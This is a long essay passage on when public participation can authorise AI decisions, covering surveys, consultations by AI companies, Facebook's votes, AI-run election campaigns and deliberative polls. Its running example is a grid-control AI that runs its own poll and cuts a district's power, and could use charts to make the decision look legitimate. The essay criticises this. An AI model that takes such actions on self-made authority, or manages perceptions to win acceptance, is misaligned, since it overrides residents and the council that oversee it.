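One explanation is turnout. The agency wrote to all 16 million people on the electoral roll, and 79.5 per cent replied. About 7.8 million said yes, slightly under half of everyone invited. Supporters would have been a minority of the whole roll only if fewer than about 6 in 100 of those who didn't reply agreed with them. In the grid poll, the threshold was about a third. The Australian result was therefore much better evidence of what voters wanted.

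Opinion polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage for years without Parliament changing the law, so better evidence isn't the whole explanation. The survey differed from those polls in several ways. The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, had promised beforehand to let Parliament vote on a bill if the answer was yes and to leave the law alone if it was no. Both sides campaigned for about two months, knowing that the result would matter. Opponents were also able to contest the survey in the High Court, which ruled against them before the agency sent out the forms.

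Of these features, the promise was probably the main reason the survey was decisive. Without it, a government that disliked the result could have dismissed it as one more poll. The promise was credible because Turnbull's government controlled most of the parliamentary timetable and voters could punish it for breaking its word. Debate and high turnout made it harder for the losing side to say that the public hadn't understood the question or hadn't had a chance to answer. We can't tell whether the promise would have been enough with a turnout of 30 per cent, because there was only one such survey.

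The question's consequences were also unusually clear. A senator had already published a draft bill and the main change was easy to describe, whereas British voters had nothing comparable in 2016.

None of these features allowed the survey to change the law. Parliament did that, and it could have refused. Legalizing same-sex marriage also took little away from those who voted no, whereas a yes in the grid poll takes electricity from people who may have opposed the plan. Even so, many gay Australians objected that their fellow citizens shouldn't be voting on their rights. On Christiano's view, a majority for no would have shown Parliament what most voters thought, but it couldn't have settled whether the existing law treated same-sex couples as equals.

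### An experiment on accepting defeat

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. It is closer to perceived legitimacy than to consent in the sense of waiving a right, and an AI system may be able to increase it. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 people in the United States, recruited online.

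The participants voted on three proposals about work: a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. Some had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a chart of the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted that each would support the proposal. They could click on a person, read about that person's background and hear clips from the interview. The researchers assigned people to four groups:

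| | Saw the chart | Did not see the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 | 48 |
| Gave no interview | 44 | 47 |

Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. Among people who hadn't given an interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person past about three-quarters of those who hadn't seen the chart. Their sense that they understood how the group had reached the decision rose by 0.77 standard deviations. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and that estimate is less certain, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The chart had no clear effect on support for the policies themselves.

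The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't clearly increase their trust. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

The researchers also interviewed 22 participants. One who hadn't seen the chart suspected that the process was "rigged", and others wanted to know who had voted which way and why. Some remained dissatisfied after seeing the chart. One made an objection that illustrates Cohen's point: majority support wasn't a reason for a policy, since it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business.

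The decisions in the experiment weren't real. The researchers chose which people appeared on the chart so that every participant lost. Supporters of the 30-dollar minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and learned that it had failed, while opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it and learned that it had passed. This was a sensible way to study losing, but the experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and the chart raised it even though no vote had produced the results.

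A similar chart might help residents understand a council decision that went against them, particularly if they could hear from people who would otherwise have been in danger during a blackout. The grid system could use the same chart to make its own decision more acceptable to the district, and might well succeed, but this wouldn't strengthen its right to cut the power. The experiment had no group of winners for comparison and couldn't separate the effect of the voices from that of the numbers.

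### Whether people can authorise an AI's decisions by vote

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, thinks a community can authorise policies that an AI has designed. He imagines a system, Landru, which studies surveys and social media and proposes better policies than any politician does. The public grows used to following its advice and eventually votes in a referendum to let it make every decision. Landru then tracks what people want and adjusts its policies accordingly.

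Slater assumes that the policies are good and match what people would choose if fully informed, but he still thinks something important is missing. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. She could rightly feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. If she had told the assistant to make all such decisions, he wouldn't have wronged her, but she still wouldn't have made them herself.

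Slater explains the loss in terms of autonomy. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, he takes autonomy to mean deciding what is valuable and taking responsibility for living by that decision. He argues that a community also needs to be responsible for its important choices. Landru's constant surveys don't make the community responsible, because the people answering them never decide on a policy. Slater's argument therefore counts against treating the grid poll as authorisation, although he is more open than many critics to letting AI write policy.

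Slater's solution is for the AI to propose policies and the public to vote on them. The public must have a regular say, so one referendum that hands over power indefinitely isn't enough. People must also be able to learn why the AI prefers a policy to the alternatives. Slater doesn't expect everyone to follow the technical explanation, as long as some people can understand it and explain it to others. He thinks the public can't authorise a proposal if nobody can find out how the system reached it.

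The grid system could meet these conditions fairly easily. Each spring it could publish a plan for the summer, explain why it chose certain districts and what alternatives it considered, and submit the plan to a city-wide vote held under the council's rules. On Slater's view, the city could then authorise the plan even though no human wrote it.

But Slater is mainly concerned with whether the public as a whole governs itself, and the people in the district might ask why the city's autonomy should matter more than theirs. He admits that applying ideas about personal autonomy to groups is controversial. To answer them, he would need something like Christiano's argument that an equal vote treats the losers as equals, together with its limits where the same minority keeps losing. It is also unclear how much explanation is enough, since Slater counts electing representatives as a form of authorisation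 even though voters often don't understand their policies in any detail.

### Whether adding up opinions is democratic

Several critics think that AI researchers use the word "democratic" too freely. In 2022, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* to a project called "Democratic AI", which had trained a system to design economic rules that most players of a game would prefer. They argued that democracy also involves leadership, competing organisations and debate in which people may change their minds. A system that only finds the most popular policy leaves these out.

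Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov made a related criticism in 2025. As Steingrüber and Baum describe it, the criticism is that none of the current proposals for aligning AI democratically uses a democratic procedure. These proposals include collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training a model on people's choices between answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles.

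Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into an AI, and that a developer can use any of them whether experts or the public chose the values. A city could hold a proper vote on a list of principles and then train its grid system to follow them. The reply seems right, but it doesn't help a developer who skipped the vote. If a company pays a few thousand people to compare answers and trains its model on the results, the technique doesn't give those people, or anyone else, control over what the model does.

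In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) criticise the idea that there is a collective will for a machine to find. They argue that what the people want always depends partly on the method used to represent it, such as an election, a poll or a language model's summary. They compare these representations to a compass, which helps travellers decide where to go but doesn't determine their route. They support using AI to help people understand each other and discover unexpected agreement, but warn against treating its summaries as binding decisions.

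An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that democratic values keep changing as people argue, cooperate and criticise each other's behaviour. If a developer collects people's preferences once and builds them into a system, even an accurate record may therefore soon be out of date. Residents who accept power cuts in June could change their minds by August, after hearing how the cuts harmed a neighbour.

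A defender of the grid poll could answer that elections add up hasty opinions too, since many voters know little about the policies on offer and nobody checks whether they have listened to the other side. This is a fair objection to anyone who believes that careful thought by each voter makes an election democratic. But an election also fills an office with known powers, and voters can later remove the person who holds it. Christiano and Pettit can therefore explain why a badly informed electorate may still have authority, while Estlund would have to concede that very careless voting weakens that authority.

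Steingrüber and Baum question whether a democratic procedure is always necessary. They don't think a developer coerces the owner of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat, because she can use another assistant or go to the shop. On this view, being able to choose between differently designed systems can sometimes protect people better than voting on the design of a single one. They also worry that a very diverse public might agree on too little to guide an AI, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation. But people in the district can't easily switch grids when the system cuts their power. They need some control over the grid they have, and a poll that someone else wrote, counted and acted on doesn't give them that.

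## Public consultations on AI and the authority they were given

Most of the public consultations that AI companies and governments have held since 2023 collected opinions but did not change who had the power to decide. They would probably be a poor model for a city that wanted to give residents control over its grid system.

### Two scales of participation

The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein set out the best-known scale in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), drawing on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. The bottom two of its eight rungs are manipulation, where officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support, and therapy, where officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem to cure. Informing tells people about their rights and options but gives them no way to answer. Consultation asks for their opinions but doesn't guarantee that these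 will count. Placation gives a few hand-picked residents seats on a board, but officials can still reject their advice. Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say.

Residents first gain power on the sixth rung of Arnstein's ladder, partnership, where they negotiate a plan with officials and share the decisions. With delegated power, residents have a majority of the votes or a veto over a particular programme, and with citizen control they run it themselves. Arnstein classed attitude surveys as consultation. She wrote that if officials go no further, residents have only "participated in participation".

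In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) drew on Arnstein's ladder and other scales to design the Democracy Levels, a scale for decisions about AI. It grades how much of a decision passes from a unilateral authority, which can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process, in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. The examples in the table apply the scale to the power cuts.

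| Level | What passes to the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council writes the rules for power cuts by itself. |
| L1 | Advice. The authority decides when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer. | The council asks a residents' panel for its views. |
| L2 | A complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel writes the rules, and the council may veto them on listed grounds. |
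| L3 | A decision that the authority can't veto, if it is feasible and within the panel's remit | The council must adopt the panel's rules. |
| L4 | The start of the process as well. A stated condition triggers a binding decision automatically. | A panel must meet whenever engineers forecast a shortage. |
| L5 | Control of the system itself, through bodies that check one another | Residents' bodies also decide what triggers a panel and how it works. |

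Arnstein would have called L1 tokenism. L2 is harder to place on her ladder because its position depends on how easily the authority can use its veto.

A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants represent the public, know enough and have time to deliberate, and they warn against binding anyone to a badly made decision. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent users. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they reach only L1 because they inform Meta's decisions without binding it.

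The levels on this scale measure how much power an authority passes on. The grid system had none, so its poll would not reach L3 even if the system had to follow the majority, though it could look that democratic.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023 it wanted to see what the public would put in one, so it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

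*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise with 1,002 participants. They roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They could add their own after 30 votes, which would take five minutes at ten seconds a statement. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

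The researchers wrote the 21 opening statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing constitution. They also removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they dropped a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot couldn't report anything. The researchers, rather than the participants, made this reasonable technical judgement.

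To choose among the 275, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by voting pattern. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other scores 0.765. One with 95 per cent and 60 per cent scores 0.57, even if the first group is four times as large, which would mean that 88 per cent of all participants agree. Unlike the veto core, this method protects a small group as much as a large one, but only if the software identifies it as a group.

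The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare the two constitutions. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. A different cut-off would have produced a different public constitution from the same votes.

Anthropic trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues think the exercise arguably reached L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for editing the statements and for accepting or rejecting the result, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result whatever it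 was.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in a survey to improve it. They didn't read the document. OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects, and each participant took between five and 20 of them, ranking four possible answers to each and giving reasons.

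OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement may have had little to do with the Spec, since OpenAI had earlier trained the model on human preference data. People and the model disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

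Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles. It was least willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, so participants had the least influence over them.

Nobody asked the participants whether they supported the final proposals, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation. It also acknowledges that people judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, and that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. The survey was a clear case of L1. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless describes such feedback as helping to "keep humanity in control" of AI. Participants never saw the resulting rules, so they influenced them but did not control them.

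### Better decisions and permission to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project asked about control more directly in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey. In that round, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 people in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Experts in AI and democracy helped inform the questions, and participants could give their own views and vote on one another's ideas.

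Agreeing that AI could make better decisions doesn't authorise it to do anything, because it is only a judgement of ability. A patient can think that a surgeon at another hospital is better than her own without letting either of them operate. The statement also didn't specify an AI system, a kind of decision or a period of time, so a developer relying on it couldn't say what people had permitted. And 1,103 people couldn't have given permission for everyone else in their countries.

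Participants drew a similar distinction. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Only 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified.

The organisers call the survey "a structured global dialogue — not a nationally representative opinion poll." They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for finding research volunteers. They wanted the survey to inform later policy discussions but didn't tie it to a particular decision, so it is hard to place even at L1.

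Among participants, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view wouldn't change anything. A study of government consultations on AI suggests that this belief was reasonable.

### Government consultations in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. Australia asked how to support responsible AI, the United States asked about AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia asked about a plan for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. In each case, a government body wrote the questions and kept the authority to decide.

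Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is about 20 comments per million people in Australia and roughly one per million in each of the other two countries. Individuals wrote 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of those that Australia published. In Colombia, more than half came from academia. Australia also held discussions, including an online town hall with 345 participants.

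Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries did too little to publicise the consultations and didn't appear responsive to the comments they received. They use the International Association for Public Participation's scale, which runs from informing people to empowering them. At its second step, consultation, officials promise to explain how the public's input affected the decision, but the governments often failed to do this.

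The low numbers matter less than this failure to respond. Comments aren't counted as votes, so one engineer who finds a mistake in a draft rule may help more than a thousand people who say they dislike it. The governments also didn't need authority from 326 or 510 comments, because they already had it from their laws and elections. Since 1946, American agencies have had to invite public comments before making most regulations, but they still make the final decision.

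### Facebook's user votes

Facebook went further and promised to treat some user votes as binding. EPIC, an American privacy group, explains the rule in *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012). If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to the site's policies, Facebook would hold a vote, and the result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

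Facebook held three such votes. Ortutay (2009) reported the first in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the result of the second. Facebook's vice-president Elliot Schrage announced the third in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

| Vote | People who voted | Approximate number needed | Result | What Facebook did |
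|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | Nearly three-quarters for the new rules | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 270 million | 87 per cent for the existing policies | Adopted the new policies |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 300 million | 88 per cent for the existing policies | Adopted the new policies |

Under its rules, this system came close to L4, because comments could trigger a binding vote. But every vote was advisory in the end, and Facebook adopted its own proposal each time. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reported that the December 2012 proposal included ending users' power to vote on policy changes. That result would have been binding only if more than twice as many people had voted as in that year's American presidential election.

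Facebook could reply that it had published the threshold beforehand and followed it. It also had good reason to doubt that fewer than one user in a thousand represented the rest. But the threshold meant that users who never saw the question helped the company as much as users who supported it. Researchers had already called the process "democracy theatre" in 2009, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. ITPro also reported that Facebook intended to lower the threshold, but it was still 30 per cent in 2012.

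Facebook replaced its old policies despite 589,141 votes to keep them. Users' comments had more effect. Schrage wrote that the comments, together with talks with regulators, led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing information with affiliated companies.

If turnout had passed 30 per cent, the result would have been binding because the company that controlled the policies had promised to follow it.

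### Candidates who promised to follow a poll

Two campaigns for parliament built around AI offered to use polls in a similar way: if elected, the candidate would vote as people directed.

In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve". An AI avatar would talk to voters and help develop policies. Desmarais (2024), in *Steve for PM?*, reported that Endacott would adopt only policies with more than 50 per cent support. That support had to come from "validators", who would score policies from 1 to 10 every week. According to NBC New York, Endacott was looking for thousands of validators, particularly Brighton residents with long commutes, because he thought these commuters represented ordinary people. Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar* gives the number of validators as 500.

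It isn't clear how scores out of ten would be converted into 50 per cent support. If a policy needed half of the available points, it could pass even though most validators disliked it. For example, if 40 per cent gave it 10 and the other 60 per cent gave it 3, the average would be 5.8. A larger problem is that Endacott chose which kind of resident to ask, whereas a delegate in the usual sense follows the constituents as a whole.

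The Electoral Commission said that the member of parliament would be the human candidate, not any AI he chose to use. If Endacott had won, he would therefore have had a member's powers whether or not he kept his promise to the validators. He came last with 179 votes, or 0.3 per cent, according to NDTV.

Young members of Colombia's Zenú community built Gaitana, an AI system, to help them make local decisions together. In March 2026 it stood for seats in the national legislature reserved for Indigenous people. El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026) reports that the National Electoral Council rejected the original candidacy as unconstitutional but accepted a version with human candidates. One of them, the engineer Carlos Redondo, said that an AI would summarise each bill in infographics, the community would vote on it online, and the elected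 member would follow the result. NDTV's *Meet Gaitana, Blue-Coloured AI Bot Running For A Seat In Colombian Parliament* adds that the side with more than 50 per cent would win.

This was a more serious proposal than AI Steve, because it grew out of how an existing community made decisions and would have asked people about actual bills. But whoever summarises a 200-page bill in a few pictures has a lot of influence over the vote. The organisers planned to record the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, which would help people check the count but not whether the summary was fair.

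Who could vote was less clear. Redondo spoke of the community, while Acosta (2026), in *'Gaitana IA'*, reported that Colombian citizens could subscribe through a link. Co-founder Natalia Aase told Acosta that at least 100 people had to approve each decision, and that nobody could manipulate them without knowing who they were. But if the voters were anonymous, the Zenú couldn't tell how many of the 100 belonged to their community.

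Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat, and did not win a place in Congress. If Redondo had won, his power to pass laws would have come from the election, not from the platform.

### Consultation or market research

In November 2026 the newsletter Obsolete dismissed Anthropic's public constitution as "little more than dressed up 'market research'", because companies decide whether and how to use what people tell them. It also objected that developers ask people how they would adjust AI, but not whether anyone should build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In a February 2026 podcast, he suggested representative governments might eventually have input into Claude's constitution, but said legislatures are too slow for that now.

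People who have organised such exercises argue that influence is worth having even without control. Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them, and that this leads to better policy and more trust. He cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after it introduced new ways to consult citizens. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of COVID-19 unusually well, so the consultations probably account for only part of the rise.

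Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, prefer to compare a company with its own past practice or with similar companies rather than with a democratic ideal. They warn that attempting too much at once can backfire. They also want people to use their levels to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

The reply is a good reason for companies to consult people, but it is not an answer to the charge that they keep all the power. The evidence that consultation improves decisions is convincing. The public's constitution produced a less biased model, and comments improved Facebook's policies even when votes didn't. But market research has the same benefit. A car maker that surveys drivers may build a better car, and it still decides which car to build.

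Anthropic and OpenAI went further than most market researchers by publishing participants' responses, which lets outsiders check which views the companies set aside. Publishing them doesn't address Obsolete's complaint about the question itself. A participant in Anthropic's exercise could have proposed that the company stop building more powerful models, but the researchers would presumably have removed the statement as irrelevant because it wasn't a rule a chatbot could follow.

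## How much participation a consequential AI action needs

The amount of participation should presumably depend on what is at stake. A weekend of public deliberation before a city adjusts its library thermostats would waste everybody's time, but using a two-minute poll to decide whether the grid system may cut power to a street where someone depends on a ventilator would be much worse. Medical ethicists have argued since the 1980s about whether a similar principle holds for patients' decisions.

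### A standard that rises with risk

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient must understand and reason better to make a risky decision than to make a safe one. A mildly confused patient might be competent to choose between two equally good antibiotics but not to refuse an operation that would save her life. Doctors can mistakenly accept a harmful decision from a patient who isn't competent to make it, or overrule a patient who is. The first mistake is worse when the decision could do more harm, so Buchanan and Brock would require more ability for riskier decisions.

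The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten. Her skill is the same whether failure would mean losing a nice breakfast or a place at chef school. Supporters of the rising standard accept this, but think it fair to ask for a higher success rate when the consequences of failure are worse.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviews 41 works on the question. Twenty-two supported raising the required level of ability as risk increases, 12 supported requiring only stronger evidence that the patient had the ordinary level, and seven endorsed neither view. A common complaint was that a doctor who disliked a patient's decision could call it risky, raise the standard and declare her incompetent.

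Another complaint is that if an operation is safe and refusing it is dangerous, a patient could be competent to accept it but not to refuse it. The philosopher Mark Wicclair finds this unacceptable. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* replies that getting a sum right gives us reason to trust someone's arithmetic, and getting it wrong gives us reason to doubt it. That is fair when one answer is clearly right, but nobody can mark a resident's view of the power cuts right or wrong.

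Buchanan and Brock were writing about people who make decisions about their own treatment. The grid system would be acting on other people, so it should have to meet the higher standard. A careless version of the rising standard would instead require more from residents who say no to the cuts than from those who say yes, because refusing also risks a blackout.

Some critics also object that the rising standard confuses whether a patient is competent with whether others should respect her decision. Polls can lead to the same confusion. More participation can improve a decision by someone entitled to make it, but it doesn't replace that entitlement.

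Suppose, then, that the council has the legal power to allow the cuts and wants to use it only if the people affected would accept them. Let *B* be the good the cuts do if those people would accept them, *L* the harm if they wouldn't, and *p* the probability that they would. Allowing the cuts is worthwhile on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

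If the possible harm equals the possible good, the council needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. If the harm is nine times as large, it needs to be more than 90 per cent confident. This is the more modest view in the medical debate, that higher stakes call for better evidence. The 62 per cent who said yes to the grid system are one weak piece of evidence about *p*, not the value of *p* itself.

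### What should raise the bar

Severity enters the formula directly as *L*, which reversibility reduces. If officials could notice a mistake within a day and undo nine tenths of the harm, an electricity cut that required 90 per cent confidence would require only about 47 per cent. But someone has to notice the mistake, and someone has to have the power to stop the cut. Even if the system can restore a household's electricity in seconds, the insulin in the fridge may already be useless.

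People can also lose the power to reverse something when they want to use it. In August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado found that they couldn't turn their thermostats much below 78°F (26°C). They had joined a voluntary scheme run by the electricity company Xcel Energy in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Members could normally override the company's settings, but the terms let Xcel block this in an energy emergency, which some members hadn't realised.

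An action needs wider participation if it affects people nobody asked. Commuters to the district would lose an afternoon's work, and patients from the next town might depend on the district's dialysis clinic. Bachmann and colleagues note that people often disregard such harms or treat them as outside issues. The council could invite the commuters to take part, or appoint someone to speak for the patients.

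The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small benefits across the city could outweigh the loss of one person's ventilator. Increasing *p* would not prevent this. To protect a minority from a heavy burden, the council would have to limit what any household must bear, compensate those who bear most, or give them power to block the plan.

When an action is new, its harm and the public's reaction are harder to predict. Residents who have lived through rotating blackouts know what they are agreeing to, but those who have never had an AI system control their power supply are partly guessing. They would learn more from a trial on two afternoons, with permission that ends on a set date, than from another poll question.

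The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that consent procedures in medicine should be more robust when the decision turns on controversial values, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. The second condition fits the grid system, which ran its own poll. Someone else could have written the question and counted the answers with very little extra effort.

Asking more people is sometimes a poor form of protection. In research on anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach, which few patients can assess, so legal and technical safeguards help more than consent forms do. Residents of the district are also poorly placed to judge whether a hacker could take over the remote switches, so the council should employ someone who can.

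### What deliberation adds

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Researchers survey a representative sample. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same survey again. The deliberative poll is a form of mini-public, but it measures individual opinions rather than asking the group for a joint verdict.

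Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers. The share willing to pay somewhat more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. The share of Republicans among them who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. In both cases, a brief poll taken beforehand would have recorded only the opinions people held before the discussions.

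In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) held a deliberative poll on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The 319 American participants met by video, and AI software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to talk.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |
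| The glasses choose what to record but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The wearer controls processing, and the glasses record only when told to | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people may use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| No rules govern the use of the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

None of the majorities changed sides, so a brief poll would have picked the same winners, but it would have given a much vaguer picture of the people on the losing side. Opposition to glasses that decide on their own what to record rose by 18.0 points after deliberation, from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, while support fell by only 2.2. The share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle by 6.4, so deliberation on this question mainly helped undecided people make up their minds.

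Participants in the discussions also raised exceptions that a yes-or-no question would not have revealed. Many who disliked automatic recording would allow it for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without constantly giving permission, and some wanted the glasses to switch themselves on in an emergency. Residents discussing power cuts might likewise agree to them except on the street with the care home, which would be far more useful for an engineer to know than that 60 people had said yes.

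The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, rose from 51 to 79 per cent, but the share who knew what kind of data large language models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent. The Stanford lab's report compares participants' opinions with those of a control group that didn't deliberate, but only before the event, so the comparison can't show how much opinion would have changed without the deliberation. About 20 per cent of participants thought the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their group.

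Another forum that month, involving Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies, covered AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India deliberated. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for example, the agent had to get approval before completing an action. In effect, the participants proposed a standard that rises with risk. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event a possible blueprint for further discussion, which is not a promise to follow the results.

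Small groups need their own samples. Organisers recruited 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. A random sample of 52 has a wide margin of error, up to 14 points, but a national sample of 202 would normally include only three or four Coloradans. A deliberative poll on the grid would need a separate sample from the district for the same reason.

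### Time and the right to leave

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which is funded by the waste producers, began looking for a place to bury the country's used nuclear fuel. It promised to build only where the hosts were informed and willing. Twenty-two communities entered the process, and any of them could leave any time before signing a final agreement.

Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario, stayed in the site selection process. In April 2024 it held a vote on whether to continue, and about 77 per cent of the 640 voters said yes. The council then formally declared the township willing. In November the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site, also voted to continue, but said this did not mean it approved the project. The organisation chose the site that month, though the project still needed regulators' approval.

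Ignace residents answered a question about as short as the one in the grid poll, but only after 14 years in which they could read studies, question the engineers, hear opponents and watch how the organisation behaved. They could also see who would act on their answer and that other bodies still had to agree.

A long process can also put pressure on a community. The organisation paid for local projects during the search, and its agreement with Ignace was worth about 170 million dollars over 80 years. A town that has planned its future around such a sum may find it hard to refuse. A long process doesn't necessarily produce agreement, either. In South Bruce, the other finalist, voters split 51 to 49 in favour after years of argument. The process also didn't settle who counted as a host. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, and the Eagle Lake First Nation, which the organisation had not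 treated as a host, went to court over the choice.

Britain's policy for England, published in 2018, comes closer to letting a poll decide. A community may spend more than a decade in talks and geological surveys before the government's developer can seek final permission to build. Near the end, the project must pass a "test of public support" among residents of the area, which can be a referendum, a formal consultation or statistically representative polling.

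So a representative poll could be the community's final say on a site that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. That seems defensible, because the policy defines the poll's purpose in advance and the developer still needs planning consent and safety permits. But the poll would leave out most residents, and some of them might feel cheated after waiting ten years for a say. A referendum would avoid this at little extra cost.

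The relevant local councils can withdraw at any time before the test, and some have. East Riding of Yorkshire Council left in February 2024, within a month of the talks becoming public, and Lincolnshire County Council left in 2025 after about four years. A district could have a similar right to withdraw from the grid plan each spring, though the right would be much less useful once the power is off.

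### Control after the first yes

Residents who are happy for the grid system to forecast demand haven't agreed to let it disconnect anybody. Bachmann and colleagues want the people affected to authorise each use separately, and they accept that the right answer may be to use no AI at all. Their example is digital phrenology, software that claims to read people's character from their faces, which those affected might reject however well it worked.

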